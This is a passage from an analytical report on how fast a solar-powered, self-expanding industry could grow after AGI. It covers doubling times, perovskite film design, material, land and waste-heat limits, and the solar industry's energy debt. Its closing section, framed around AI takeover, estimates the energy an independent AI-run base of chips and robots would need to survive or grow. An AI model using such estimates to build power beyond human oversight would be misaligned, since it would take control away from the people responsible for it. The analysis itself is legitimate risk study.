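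With half of output reinvested and an average lag of half a year, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years. Reinvesting only 30 per cent lengthens the first doubling to 5.3 years. Raising the share above about 70 per cent makes no difference, because the factories that make machinery and building materials cannot expand any faster.

None of these calculations predicts that such growth will happen. Vasco Grilo made this criticism when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

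### Two other approaches

Forethought calls the rapid growth of automated physical production an "industrial explosion" and also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. The estimate compares the value of capital and robots with the value of what they can produce. It does not calculate how much energy the growth would need, so its agreement with Binder's Part 1 is weak evidence about whether a solar-powered industry could grow that fast. Forethought expects physical automation to come after the automation of mental work and to speed up growth more gradually. Robots have been improving more slowly than AI software, and data about physical tasks are expensive to collect.

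Lemoine's 2025 growth model includes energy directly, but it covers whether growth can continue rather than how fast it can go. If human workers have to make the solar panels, the size of the workforce eventually limits the energy supply. Robots that make both panels and more robots remove this limit, as long as energy production yields a large enough surplus over the energy it uses.

The two-product economy meets this condition if its machines last longer than 1.25 years on average. Present solar power meets the condition easily, because even with Binder's payback time of 1.57 years, panels that last 30 years return about 19 times the energy invested in them.

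## Light, short-lived solar systems built for fast growth

Most of a solar panel's weight comes from parts that make it last for decades. A kilowatt of present-day panels weighs 54 kilograms, of which the glass and aluminium frame make up 86 per cent. An industry that doubled every few weeks would gain little from such durability. If it doubled every 16 days and had enough room, it would grow several million-fold in a year, so panels from the start of the year would supply almost none of its energy by the end.

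In June 2026 Binder published a design for a solar power system that has to last only one year. He calculates that the system and the factories that make it could double in about 16 days, including overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of power line. He expects an electric economy using present technology to double in closer to two years than one. Nobody has built the system, which he designed with help from the AI model Claude.

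### Film, cables, power line and batteries

The panel is a plastic film about as thick as a sheet of paper, weighing 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough, compared with 130 micrometres for a silicon wafer. In this arrangement, called a tandem cell, the upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through.

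A square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules (MJ) to make. Nearly half of that goes into the plastic and 30 per cent into thin barriers of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture. The perovskite layers take only 7 per cent.

Binder assumes a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25 per cent efficiency, and after a fifth is lost to dust, heat and wiring, the film produces an average of 40 watts. The payback time of the film is therefore:

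40 watts × 86,400 seconds = 3.46 MJ a day, and 4.08 ÷ 3.46 = 1.2 days

Almost all of the improvement over present panels comes from using less material. The film takes about 41 MJ per kilogram to make, compared with about 47 for a silicon panel, but a kilowatt of film weighs only 0.4 kilograms, compared with 54 for silicon panels.

Copper cables carry the current to a converter at the centre of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission. A converter built today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry growing this fast. Binder chose ordinary silicon instead, which requires a heavier iron core. An aluminium line on steel towers then carries the power at 500 kilovolts. A 1,000-kilometre line contains about 3 kilograms of aluminium and 13 kilograms of steel per kilowatt.

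Iron-air batteries store about 12 hours of output for use at night. They lose 45 per cent of the energy that passes through them, and the line loses another tenth, so the system with both needs about 50 per cent more film. The table gives the days of output needed to build each part, with small rounding differences.

| Part | No line or storage | 1,000 km line and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 1.2 | 1.8 |
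| Cables and converters | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Power line | – | 5.8 |
| Batteries | – | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | **10.4** |

Building the power line takes more than half of the energy invested in the larger system, so distance affects the payback time more than the film does. With batteries, the payback time is 4.8 days at 100 kilometres and 28 days at 3,000 kilometres. Over long distances, batteries save energy overall because without them the line has to carry the midday peak. That requires about 2.5 times as much aluminium and raises the payback time at 1,000 kilometres to 12.3 days.

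Binder's energy values for steel and aluminium are close to those given earlier for the electric routes. His value for plastic, 28 MJ per kilogram, is much lower than the figure of about 80 used above for present panels, apparently because it leaves out the energy content of the oil or gas that becomes part of the plastic. Including it would raise the film's payback time from 1.2 to about 2.2 days and the whole system's from 10.4 to about 12 days. Making the plastic from carbon dioxide would take even more energy.

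### How factories slow growth

Binder expresses the energy needed to build a factory as a break-even time, which is how long the factory must run before its products embody as much energy as it does. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build. In a year it makes 810 tonnes of metal, which embody 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in about 15.5 days.

In an industry that grows at a rate g per day, building more cells raises the energy cost of the metal by a factor of 1 + 15.5 × g. Making the aluminium for the solar system takes 2.97 days of output, so the cells add 2.97 × 15.5 × g, or 46 × g days. Similar sums for all 36 manufacturing processes add up to 154 × g days. The energy budget is then:

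10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

Here 10.4 × g is the share of output that goes into new film, lines and batteries, and 154 × g² is the share that goes into new factories. Solving for g:

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.054, or about 13 days. If factories took no energy to build, it would be about seven days.

Lighter panels would speed up growth less than the energy payback times suggest. The version with no line or storage generates the energy used to build it in 1.7 days but takes 6.7 days to double, because factories absorb more than 80 per cent of its output.

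Delays lengthen the 13 days to 16. Most manufacturing steps take hours, but refining copper and nickel takes about a week, and new film produces nothing until sunrise. On average, the energy for the solar system is used only 2.4 days before the first output. Factories take longer, typically two to three weeks. Aluminium cells and porcelain kilns take up to five weeks because their linings crack if heated too quickly.

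These delays apply only if every factory stands next to its suppliers and materials never wait. Binder also tests slower deliveries and finds that the doubling time stays below about a month even if each step in the supply chain adds 12 days. However, present supply chains can take months, and a safety stock slows growth just as a slow delivery does. Without stocks, one stopped factory would soon stop the others. If each of the 36 processes had a single plant that was down on 2 per cent of days, all 36 would be running on only 48 per cent of days. Many parallel plants would largely solve this, but a small seed would not have them.

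### How heavy the factories would be

The factory sizes are less certain than the energy in the film. Binder had Claude design the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year and estimate its construction time. He then compared the ten most important results with American industry. Most of the plants break even one to six times as fast as their present equivalents, two are slower, and the transport fleet breaks even 19 times as fast because it runs around the clock.

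He also repeated the calculation with the amount of capital American industry uses now. Ignoring delays, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. To get 32 days from the equation above, the factory term would have to be about 1,700 instead of 154.

The machines that coat the film are a good test, because the nearest real product is already made with them. NEDO's *Film-Type Perovskite Solar Cells Move Toward Practical Deployment* (2025), from a Japanese government agency, describes a Sekisui Chemical production line that coats film 30 centimetres wide at 2 to 3 metres a minute. The company is developing a version one metre wide. Uneven coating is the main difficulty, and the factory also needs strict humidity control.

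A metre-wide line at that speed would coat about 3,600 square metres a day. An industry that doubled in 16 days would have to lay 1.6 square kilometres of film a day for every gigawatt already running, which would take about 450 such lines. If each line weighed 50 tonnes and took 100 MJ per kilogram to build, building them would lengthen the doubling time from 13 to 23 days. If the dozen or so thin layers needed five lines one after another, the doubling time would be 43 days. Coating ten times faster would remove most of this delay, so fast coating may matter more to Binder's result than high efficiency or long life.

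### How long the film would last

Perovskite's best-known weakness is that moisture, heat and light damage it. Binder's film has to survive for a year outdoors, but the doubling time would hardly change if everything, including the factories, lasted only 60 days. It would be about 20 days instead of 13 if everything lasted 30 days, and about 100 days if everything lasted 20.

Laboratory cells already last long enough by this standard. *Highly stable all-perovskite tandem solar cells with targeted conversion of tin–lead surfaces* (2026) reports cells that kept 90.3 per cent of their efficiency after 500 hours of combined light and heat. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports a similar result after 700 hours of continuous operation. Film at Binder's site would take about 100 days to receive the equivalent of 500 hours of full sun.

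Outdoor results are mixed, and most come from other kinds of panel:

| Trial | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Six industrial-size perovskite-silicon modules | Stable for a year |
| Bolzano, Italy | One small perovskite-silicon cell | About 80 per cent of initial performance after eight months |
| Ispra, Italy | Two perovskite modules between glass sheets | One fell below 7 per cent efficiency within a year |

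*Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring* (Ulbrich, Remec and colleagues, 2026) reports the Berlin trial, and *Crystal-facet-directed all-vacuum-deposited perovskite solar cells* (Shen, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports the Bolzano trial. The Ispra results come from *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* and pv magazine. Even the worst of these modules would have lasted through several doublings.

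Laboratory tests at high temperature can also be harsher than real weather. In *Modelling and predicting real-world lifetime of perovskite–silicon tandem solar cells*, Orooji, Laufer and colleagues (2026) model a cell that loses a tenth of its output after 1,400 hours of full sun at 85 °C. They estimate that the same loss would take about 26 months in Phoenix and 42 in Seattle. The model covers damage from light and heat but not from moisture.

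Binder's film is probably more fragile than any of these panels. It has perovskite in both layers, and the lower one contains tin, which oxidises easily, according to *Bridging Oxidation and Crystallization Pathways in Sn–Pb Perovskites*. *Disentangling degradation pathways of narrow bandgap lead-tin perovskite material and photovoltaic devices* notes that few reports show high stability in such cells under operating conditions. Outdoor experience is also limited. PES's *The world's first all-perovskite tandem photovoltaic power station has been completed* describes a demonstration in China, announced in January 2025, with 48 small modules totalling 1.2 kilowatts.

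Plastic protects a cell from moisture less well than glass does. Ritsumeikan University (2025) tested flexible perovskite modules in high humidity. The module with the best barrier film kept 84 per cent of its efficiency, but those with leakier barriers stopped working after 1,000 hours. Binder's barriers are a micrometre thick on each side, and machines would have to deposit them over square kilometres a day with very few pinholes. Encouragingly, Sekisui expects its film to last about ten years. But according to NEDO, researchers do not yet fully understand how light and heat together damage the material.

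The assumed efficiency of 25 per cent is also higher than current flexible products achieve. Flexible modules of 0.7 square metres from a production line reach 20 per cent, according to pv magazine's *Renshine Solar hits 27.5% efficiency for flexible all-perovskite solar cell* (2025). The record for an all-perovskite tandem module is 26.2 per cent, but NSFC's *Chinese Researchers Achieve Record Efficiency for Large-Area All-Perovskite Tandem Solar Modules* (2026) gives its area as only 65 square centimetres. At half the assumed efficiency, the system would need twice as much film, but the doubling time would rise only from 13 to about 14 days.

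The batteries have a similar problem. Binder's biggest open assumption about storage is the life of the catalyst, which helps oxygen react as the battery discharges. Even if the catalyst lasted only 500 hours, in line with tests so far, it could run 12 hours a night for about six weeks, enough time for almost three doublings. Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent, which would barely affect growth.

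### Wind, dust, land and waste

A wind of 20 metres a second exerts a pressure of about 240 pascals, roughly 240 times the film's weight per unit area. If the wind got under the film, it could tear whole strips loose. The design allows 11 grams of staples per square metre, which seems very little. Ten times as much steel would add about half a day to the payback time, so stronger anchoring is practical.

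The film would lie on dusty ground, and the energy calculation leaves out cleaning. But in a fleet that doubles every 16 days, the average panel is only 23 days old. If dust reduced a panel's output by half a per cent a day, the fleet would lose about a tenth of its output. Dust storms and drifting sand could do more damage by burying the film.

Natural ground also has stones, bushes and gullies. Levelling it by moving ten centimetres of soil might take 1 MJ per square metre, a quarter of the energy needed to make the film. The levelling machines would add to the factory term, and steep or rocky land would be unsuitable.

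Once growth stopped, the industry would have to replace the whole system every year. This would take only about 3 per cent of its output, but each gigawatt would leave nearly 4,000 tonnes of used film a year, containing about 60 tonnes of lead. The batteries would leave another 28,000 tonnes of waste, mostly iron compounds that the industry could reuse. Binder does not count the energy needed to collect or recycle this waste.

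### What would change the result tenfold

The table shows how each change, made on its own, affects the 13-day doubling time. The 32-day figure is Binder's, and the other values are rough estimates from the equation above and the energy figures given earlier.

| Change | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Film at half the assumed efficiency | 14 |
| Everything, including the factories, lasts only 30 days | 20 |
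| Extra batteries for five cloudy days | 23 |
| Film ten times as heavy | 24 |
| As much factory capital as American industry uses now | 32 |
| Slow coating, with five lines in sequence | 43 |
| Only a fifth of output reinvested | 44 |
| Half a year between using energy and first output | 63 |
| Other industries grow only as fast as present methods allow | about 180 |
| Present silicon panels, without storage or transmission | about 230 |

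Only the last two changes lengthen the doubling time by a factor of ten or more. The industry would have to return to silicon panels if no light film worked, but even film that weighed a kilogram per square metre and lasted a month would be far better than silicon for fast growth. Several smaller problems together could also have a large effect. For example, present amounts of factory capital and a half-year lag would give a doubling time of about 80 days.

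The growth of other industries is the more serious limit. Binder calculated earlier that an economy with free energy and present production methods would still take about six months to double. The 32-day figure is shorter because it counts only the energy needed to build the factories, and leaves out whether the industry could make enough machine tools, robots and chips in that time.

Binder acknowledges this gap. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be slower because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He also finds them harder to analyse from basic physics. His result therefore shows that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks, but not that a whole industry could grow that fast.

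### Duckweed, algae and very small machines

Some organisms that grow on sunlight double much faster than Binder's system. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a day or two, and the fastest algae can double in a couple of hours in good conditions. Forethought makes a similar comparison with animals, because animals with brains are closer to robots. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

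Binder accepts that these examples prove fast self-replication is possible, but he thinks we can learn little from them about an electric economy. Algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. They also grow from nutrients dissolved in the water around them, while an industry has to extract metals from rock.

A rough energy calculation supports his view. A duckweed mat with 50 grams of dry matter per square metre contains about 0.9 MJ in each square metre. If it stores 3 per cent of the sunlight at Binder's site, it gains about 0.5 MJ a day, so it takes 1.7 days to store as much energy as it contains. Binder's film is already slightly faster, taking 1.2 days to gather the energy needed to make it. Duckweed can still double sooner because it needs no power lines, batteries or factories.

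Very small machines might also avoid the need for heavy batteries and conductors. Binder thinks that nanotechnology that used all its power where it was generated could perhaps double its energy supply in several days, limited mainly by the thickness of its solar panels. If it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, it would need batteries and conductors again, and its doubling time would return to weeks.

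## Fuel, mineral, land and heat limits

Repeated doubling would soon use up even a very large resource. People now use energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), mostly by burning fuel. Binder estimates that his solar film would produce about 6,000 TW if it covered all the world's land. That is more than 300 times present use, or about 8.4 doublings. Energy use would reach that level in a little over eight years if it doubled every year, and in about four months if it doubled every two weeks.

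The film would generate 6 PW, but losses in batteries and power lines would leave about 4 PW for users, which brings the limit about half a doubling closer. The starting point has a larger effect on the number of doublings available. The world's electricity output averages about 3.5 TW, almost 11 doublings below 6 PW. A seed with one gigawatt would need 14 doublings to match the world's present energy use, so it could grow for a long time before global limits mattered.

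### Oil, gas and coal

Industry burns fuel to make equipment as well as to run it. The steel and cement in a factory last for decades, but building another factory means burning more fuel to make more of both. Doubling the world's stock of buildings, machines and roads by present methods would therefore take about as much fuel as people burned to build the existing stock.

Binder estimates that about a third of all the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Building the same amount again would take another 500 billion, and transport, heating and other uses would take 200 to 500 billion more in the meantime. That would leave 500 to 800 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that are still recoverable today, but the next doubling would need at least 1,000 billion.

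The table gives his figures for all three fuels. The number of doublings for coal is a rough extension of his method.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Used to build existing capital | Still recoverable | Doublings of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 500 | 1,500 | about 1 |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 38 | 790 | about 3 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | 130 | over 10,000 | about 5 |

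The estimate for oil may be too low. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a resource estimate of 6,160 billion barrels, enough for about three doublings, although much of it is heavy oil or shale that takes a lot of energy to extract. Commercial plants already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and electric vehicles don't need liquid fuel. In his later article, Binder still calls oil the one resource that would truly run short, but he expects cheap oil to last until the economy has grown severalfold.

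For coal, climate damage would come before any shortage. If the use of all three fuels grew in proportion to the capital stock, the first doubling of that stock would release roughly 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. Each further doubling would release twice as much as the last, so three doublings would add about 3 °C. Climate damage would stop growth only if whoever ran the industry wanted to avoid it.

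### Scarce elements in solar panels

Binder also added up the materials in his light solar power system, including its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line. The table gives the amounts in millions of tonnes. The last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Output at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
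| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

These amounts cover only equipment in service. The film lasts a year, so an industry that doubled yearly would have used twice as much by any given time unless it recycled old film. The 6 PW column also overstates what the land could hold. It counts power after losses, and delivering that much would take about one and a half times the world's land.

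Caesium and iodine would run short after less than two doublings of present energy use, but neither shortage would necessarily stop growth. Caesium is a minor ingredient of the perovskite, and Binder expects other recipes could do without it. The oceans contain about a thousand times as much iodine as a 1 PW system would need, but only about 0.06 grams per tonne of water. Lifting enough seawater ten metres to supply the 100 TW system would use at least two days of that system's output, adding noticeably to its payback time of about ten days. Expanding production would also be a problem, since the 100 TW system would need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, about 300 years of present output.

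Silicon panels need no caesium or iodine, but their electrical contacts contain about 10 tonnes of silver per gigawatt of rated capacity. Silver reserves of roughly 600,000 tonnes would therefore be enough for panels with an average output of only about 13 TW. Some manufacturers already use copper contacts instead.

### Copper

Reserves are a poor measure of how much of a metal exists. The US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026) distinguishes them from resources, which include deposits that companies cannot yet mine profitably and some that nobody has found. USGS compares reserves to a "working inventory" that mining companies replenish. Copper reserves are more than 3.5 times as large as in 1970, although miners have since extracted much more copper than the 1970 reserves contained. USGS estimates that copper reserves are now 980 million tonnes, identified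 resources, which overlap with reserves, are 1.5 billion tonnes, and undiscovered resources are 3.5 billion tonnes.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that solar power from less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could increase world energy use a hundredfold. They calculate that 3.6 PW of solar plants would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, at 5.5 tonnes per megawatt. Binder's design would need about 3.2 billion tonnes for the same output.

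The real gap is wider, because the typical 5.5 tonnes of copper is per megawatt of rated power, and a plant's average output is only about a fifth of its rated power. Present plants therefore contain about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of average output, compared with 0.9 in Binder's design. Binder saves copper by using short cables, liquid-cooled converters that carry more current in thinner wire, and aluminium for the long power lines.

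MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is too optimistic in two other ways. Their area assumes 500 watts per square metre, which is the power of the sunlight rather than of the electricity generated from it. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's film produces, a hundredfold increase would take about 12 per cent of the oceans. They also count 6.58 billion tonnes of copper as available, but this counts reserves twice and includes 600 million tonnes already mined. The corrected total is about 5 billion tonnes. They add that ordinary rock contains vastly more copper, but extracting it would take the same enormous amount of energy that the auxons would need.

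Industry also needs copper for motors, transformers and buildings. People have mined about 800 million tonnes, and most of it is still in use. If a growing economy kept using copper in the same proportions, 5 billion tonnes would last slightly less than three doublings. Such use would therefore exhaust copper long before Binder's solar power system would.

The main remedy is to replace copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium conductor needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much. Using the energy values given earlier, aluminium wire takes less energy to make than copper wire once the copper ore grade falls below about 0.45 per cent, slightly less than the average now mined. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which most factories could accept.

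Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the maximum growth rate only slightly, from about 0.79 to 0.77 per year, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

### Land and sea

With storage and a long power line, each square metre of Binder's film delivers about 27 watts. Supplying 100 TW would take 3.7 million square kilometres, or 2.5 per cent of the world's land. Supplying 1 PW would take 25 per cent, including large areas that are now farms, forests or towns.

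Ordinary solar farms need more space. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) estimates that panels on 2.4 per cent of land could meet present energy use, which works out at about 5 watts per square metre. That is typical of solar farms with widely spaced rows in cloudy countries. At that density, 100 TW would take about 13 per cent of all land.

The sea has more room for solar panels. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, estimated in 2020 that very efficient panels over most of the Earth, including the oceans, could supply more than a thousand times present energy use, or about ten doublings. Floating panels already work on reservoirs and near some coasts, but they cost more than panels on land, and building them on the open ocean would be much harder.

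### Heat

Nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the present amount at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. A thousand terawatts of heat would add about 2 watts per square metre. Each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.8 °C, including the effects of added water vapour and melting ice.

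Nuclear and coal plants release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, counting the heat released when people use it. Solar panels work differently, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, give the extra heat as:

extra heat = (ground albedo − panel albedo) × sunlight × panel area

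Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is typically 0.25 to 0.45 for desert and close to zero for panels. If the ground reflects 35 per cent and the film 5 per cent, each square metre of film absorbs 60 watts more than the ground it covers, at a site with 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. It delivers 27 watts of electricity, so it adds 2.2 units of heat per unit of electricity delivered.

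The table applies this to different sources. The warming is what would eventually follow if output stayed at that level.

| Source | Heat per unit of electricity | Warming at 100 TW | Warming at 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, or coal without its carbon dioxide | 3 | 0.5 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Film on bright desert | 2.2 | 0.3 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Silicon panels on bright desert | 1.7 | 0.3 °C | 2.7 °C |
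| Film on darker ground (albedo 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.2 °C | 1.7 °C |

The solar values are probably somewhat too high, because the atmosphere would have absorbed or sent back part of the light that the bare ground reflected. But Cowern and Ahn assume a more sensitive climate, which would raise every value by about half.

Balbi and Lingam are more favourable to solar power. By their formula, panels that reflect nothing add only about 0.3 units of heat per unit of usable energy. But they count all the sunlight the panels absorb as usable, whereas Binder's system delivers about 13 per cent of the sunlight as electricity.

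Panels at sea would add very little heat, since open water is almost as dark as they are. On land, an industry could offset the warming by making other surfaces white. Cowern and Ahn suggest that the white area could be about a tenth of the solar area, but their equation implies much more. Covering dark ground with a surface that reflects 80 per cent of sunlight raises its albedo by about 0.7, so if the panels lower albedo by 0.3, the white area would have to be more than 40 per cent of the panel area. They also propose panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use, which might even cool the planet.

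In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman regards heat as the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around and expects it to push industry into space. However, heat would not slow a rapid expansion while it was happening, because oceans take decades to warm fully and an industry that doubled every 16 days could grow from 18 TW to 1 PW in about three months.

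### How soon growth could reach the heat limit

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the dates of such limits with a simple formula:

years until the limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate

By one estimate, waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. At 1 per cent growth, it would take 1,000 years.

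The main point is sound, because the time that exponential growth takes to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of that limit. At 15 per cent growth a year, even a tenfold larger limit would delay the date by only 15 years.

The 67-year estimate is much less reliable because it applies AI's growth rate to all energy use. AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.3 per cent of all energy. If only AI's energy use grew at 15 per cent a year, it would take about 40 years to reach present total energy use, and boiling would be about 107 years away.

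Warming would also be dangerous far below the boiling point. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. If all energy use grew at 15 per cent a year and released heat as fuel does, it would cause that much warming in about 35 years.

In Nachtrieb and Smith's computer simulation, fusion plants expand until they use up the heavy hydrogen in the oceans around 2200, but the heat from those plants would boil the oceans long before then. Their limit for solar power assumes that panels capture all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is about 29 times the 6 PW from solar film covering all land. They acknowledge that expensive electricity, more efficient computing or a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth.

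### Which limit comes first

The table lists the first limit that would be hard to avoid for each source. It leaves out caesium, iodine and silver, which have likely substitutes. For heat, it assumes that the industry accepts 1 °C of extra warming. The values for wind and hydropower are rough, and estimates for wind vary widely.

| Source | First limit | Where it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Supply | After one to three doublings of the capital stock |
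| Gas | Climate damage, then supply | Within about three doublings |
| Coal | Climate damage | Within about three doublings |
| Hydropower | Suitable rivers | About 2 TW |
| Wind | Suitable sites | Perhaps tens of terawatts |
| Fission with known uranium | Uranium | About 9 TW |
| Fission with uranium from seawater, or fusion | Heat | About 210 TW |
| Solar on bright desert | Heat | About 290 TW |
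| Solar at sea | Building and maintaining floating panels | Unknown, possibly several petawatts |

Desert solar power could expand to about 16 times present world energy use before it caused 1 °C of warming. An industry that already used as much energy as the world does today would reach that limit after four doublings, while a seed industry starting with one gigawatt would take about 18.

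## Starting from human-run power, and what that means for AI takeover

A self-expanding industry cannot power its own beginning. For an industry run by AI, people would have to build the first generators, machines and robots and supply the energy for that work. The solar industry is a well-measured example of such a start, because for decades it grew on energy from other power plants.

### The solar industry's energy debt

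In *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013), Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University calculated the industry's energy surplus or deficit for each year by subtracting the energy used for new solar plants from the output of existing ones. They estimated the output of the world's panels from their locations and capacity factors. They also reviewed studies of the energy needed to make and install solar plants, including parts such as mountings and inverters, and tracked how that energy requirement fell over time.

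In 2008 the solar panel industry used 75 per cent more energy than it produced, according to Golden's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013). Manufacturers were adding panels so quickly that making the new ones took more energy than all the existing ones supplied. The industry still consumed more electricity than it produced in 2010, but Dale and Benson thought it more likely than not that this had reversed by 2012.

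Solar capacity grew by an average of 45 per cent a year between 1975 and 2015, as Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016) report in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*. This is a continuous rate of 0.37 a year, so the industry could produce more energy than it used only if its energy payback time was below 1 ÷ 0.37, or 2.7 years. Carbon Commentary's *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016) gives a threshold of 2.2 years because it divides 1 by 0.45 without converting to a continuous rate. Slower growth would probably have brought an energy surplus sooner, but it would also have slowed the fall in payback time, since Louwen and colleagues find that the energy needed per watt fell by 12 to 13 per cent each time installed capacity doubled.

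After its first yearly energy surplus, the solar industry still needs time to make up its earlier deficits. Dale and Benson expected it to do so between 2015 and 2020. Louwen and colleagues, who drew on 40 studies from 1976 to 2014, think it had probably done so by 2011, or by 2017 in the worst case. The worst-case date is later mainly because it assumes that solar plants never deliver more than half of their theoretical output, rather than improving to 80 per cent as in the main case.

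Solar panels now generate much more energy than it takes to build the new ones added each year. They generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). *Snapshot 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026) puts new installations higher, at 698 gigawatts (GW), and total capacity at nearly 3,000 GW. If each kilowatt of capacity takes 1,290 kilowatt-hours to build, 698 GW takes about 900 TWh, or a third of the year's solar output. With the fuller inventories that Beck set aside, it would take just over half.

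Part of the improvement comes from slower growth, since capacity rose by only about 30 per cent in 2025. But even if it had grown by 45 per cent, construction would have used less than half of the output. If all 2,800 TWh had gone into new plants, the industry could have built about 2,200 GW, three times as much as it did.

The solar industry's early energy deficit was easy to cover because the industry was small. In 2008, solar panels generated about 12 TWh and the deficit was about 9 TWh, less than a two-thousandth of the world's electricity. The industry now generates more energy than it uses, but it still lacks energy closure because about 60 per cent of the energy for a new plant is fuel and feedstock, which solar panels do not produce.

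### From one gigawatt to one terawatt

The table shows how long a seed would take to reach an average output of one terawatt (TW), a little under a third of the world's present electricity supply. The slower case assumes a whole solar economy growing as fast as present technology allows, doubling every 17 months. The faster case uses Binder's 16-day doubling time for light solar film, a figure that covers the power system and its factories but not the production of robots and chips.

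| Average output of the seed | Doublings needed | Present technology | Fastest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 20 | 29 years | 320 days |
| 1 gigawatt | 10 | 14 years | 160 days |
| 100 gigawatts | 3.3 | 5 years | 53 days |

A one-megawatt seed is unrealistic with present methods, since a large chip factory alone can draw more than 100 megawatts.

Outside energy can shorten the early stage considerably. Suppose a base receives a constant supply from outside and puts all its energy into growth. Its own output after t years is then:

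own output = (seed + outside supply) × exp(g × t) − outside supply

With a one-gigawatt seed, 10 GW from outside and a growth rate of 0.48 a year, the base reaches one terawatt in 9.4 years instead of 14.4. Most of this gain comes from the first two years of outside supply. If the supply then stopped, the base would already produce about 19 GW by itself and would reach one terawatt 10.3 years after the start, about four years sooner than without help. Continuing the supply to the end would save only about one more year. In the fastest case, 10 GW from outside would save less than two months.

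The formula assumes that the base can also get enough machinery to use the extra energy. Existing factories could supply some of it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime, and expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months. Powering the first robots would not be a serious obstacle. If the factories made 90 million robots a year, about the number of cars they make now, and each drew an average of 500 watts, a year's production would need about 45 GW, a little over 1 per cent of the world's electricity.

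### Survival takes much less energy than growth

Suppose a small base has 10,000 AI chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, and 10,000 robots that draw an average of 500 watts each. Together they need 20 megawatts. At a desert site, about 86 megawatts of panels and 280 megawatt-hours of batteries could supply this on ordinary days. Replacing the panels every 30 years and the batteries every 15 would take about 5 per cent of the energy the base uses.

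Energy would therefore not be the main obstacle to survival. If the chips lasted five to seven years, the base would need 1,400 to 2,000 new ones a year, and making even that many takes a chip factory and all its suppliers. The 20-megawatt figure does not include the power those industries would use.

Growth needs far more energy. If the same base doubled every 17 months, building new panels and batteries would take about 53 per cent of its output, before it built any factories. Growing from one gigawatt to one terawatt with present panels and batteries would take about 9,600 TWh, nearly a third of the electricity the world now generates in a year. The panels would occupy roughly 50,000 square kilometres, about the area of Costa Rica.

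An AI population could grow for a while without more energy. Cotra suggests that AI systems might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. She expects these gains to run out eventually, after which the population would need more chips and power plants to keep growing.

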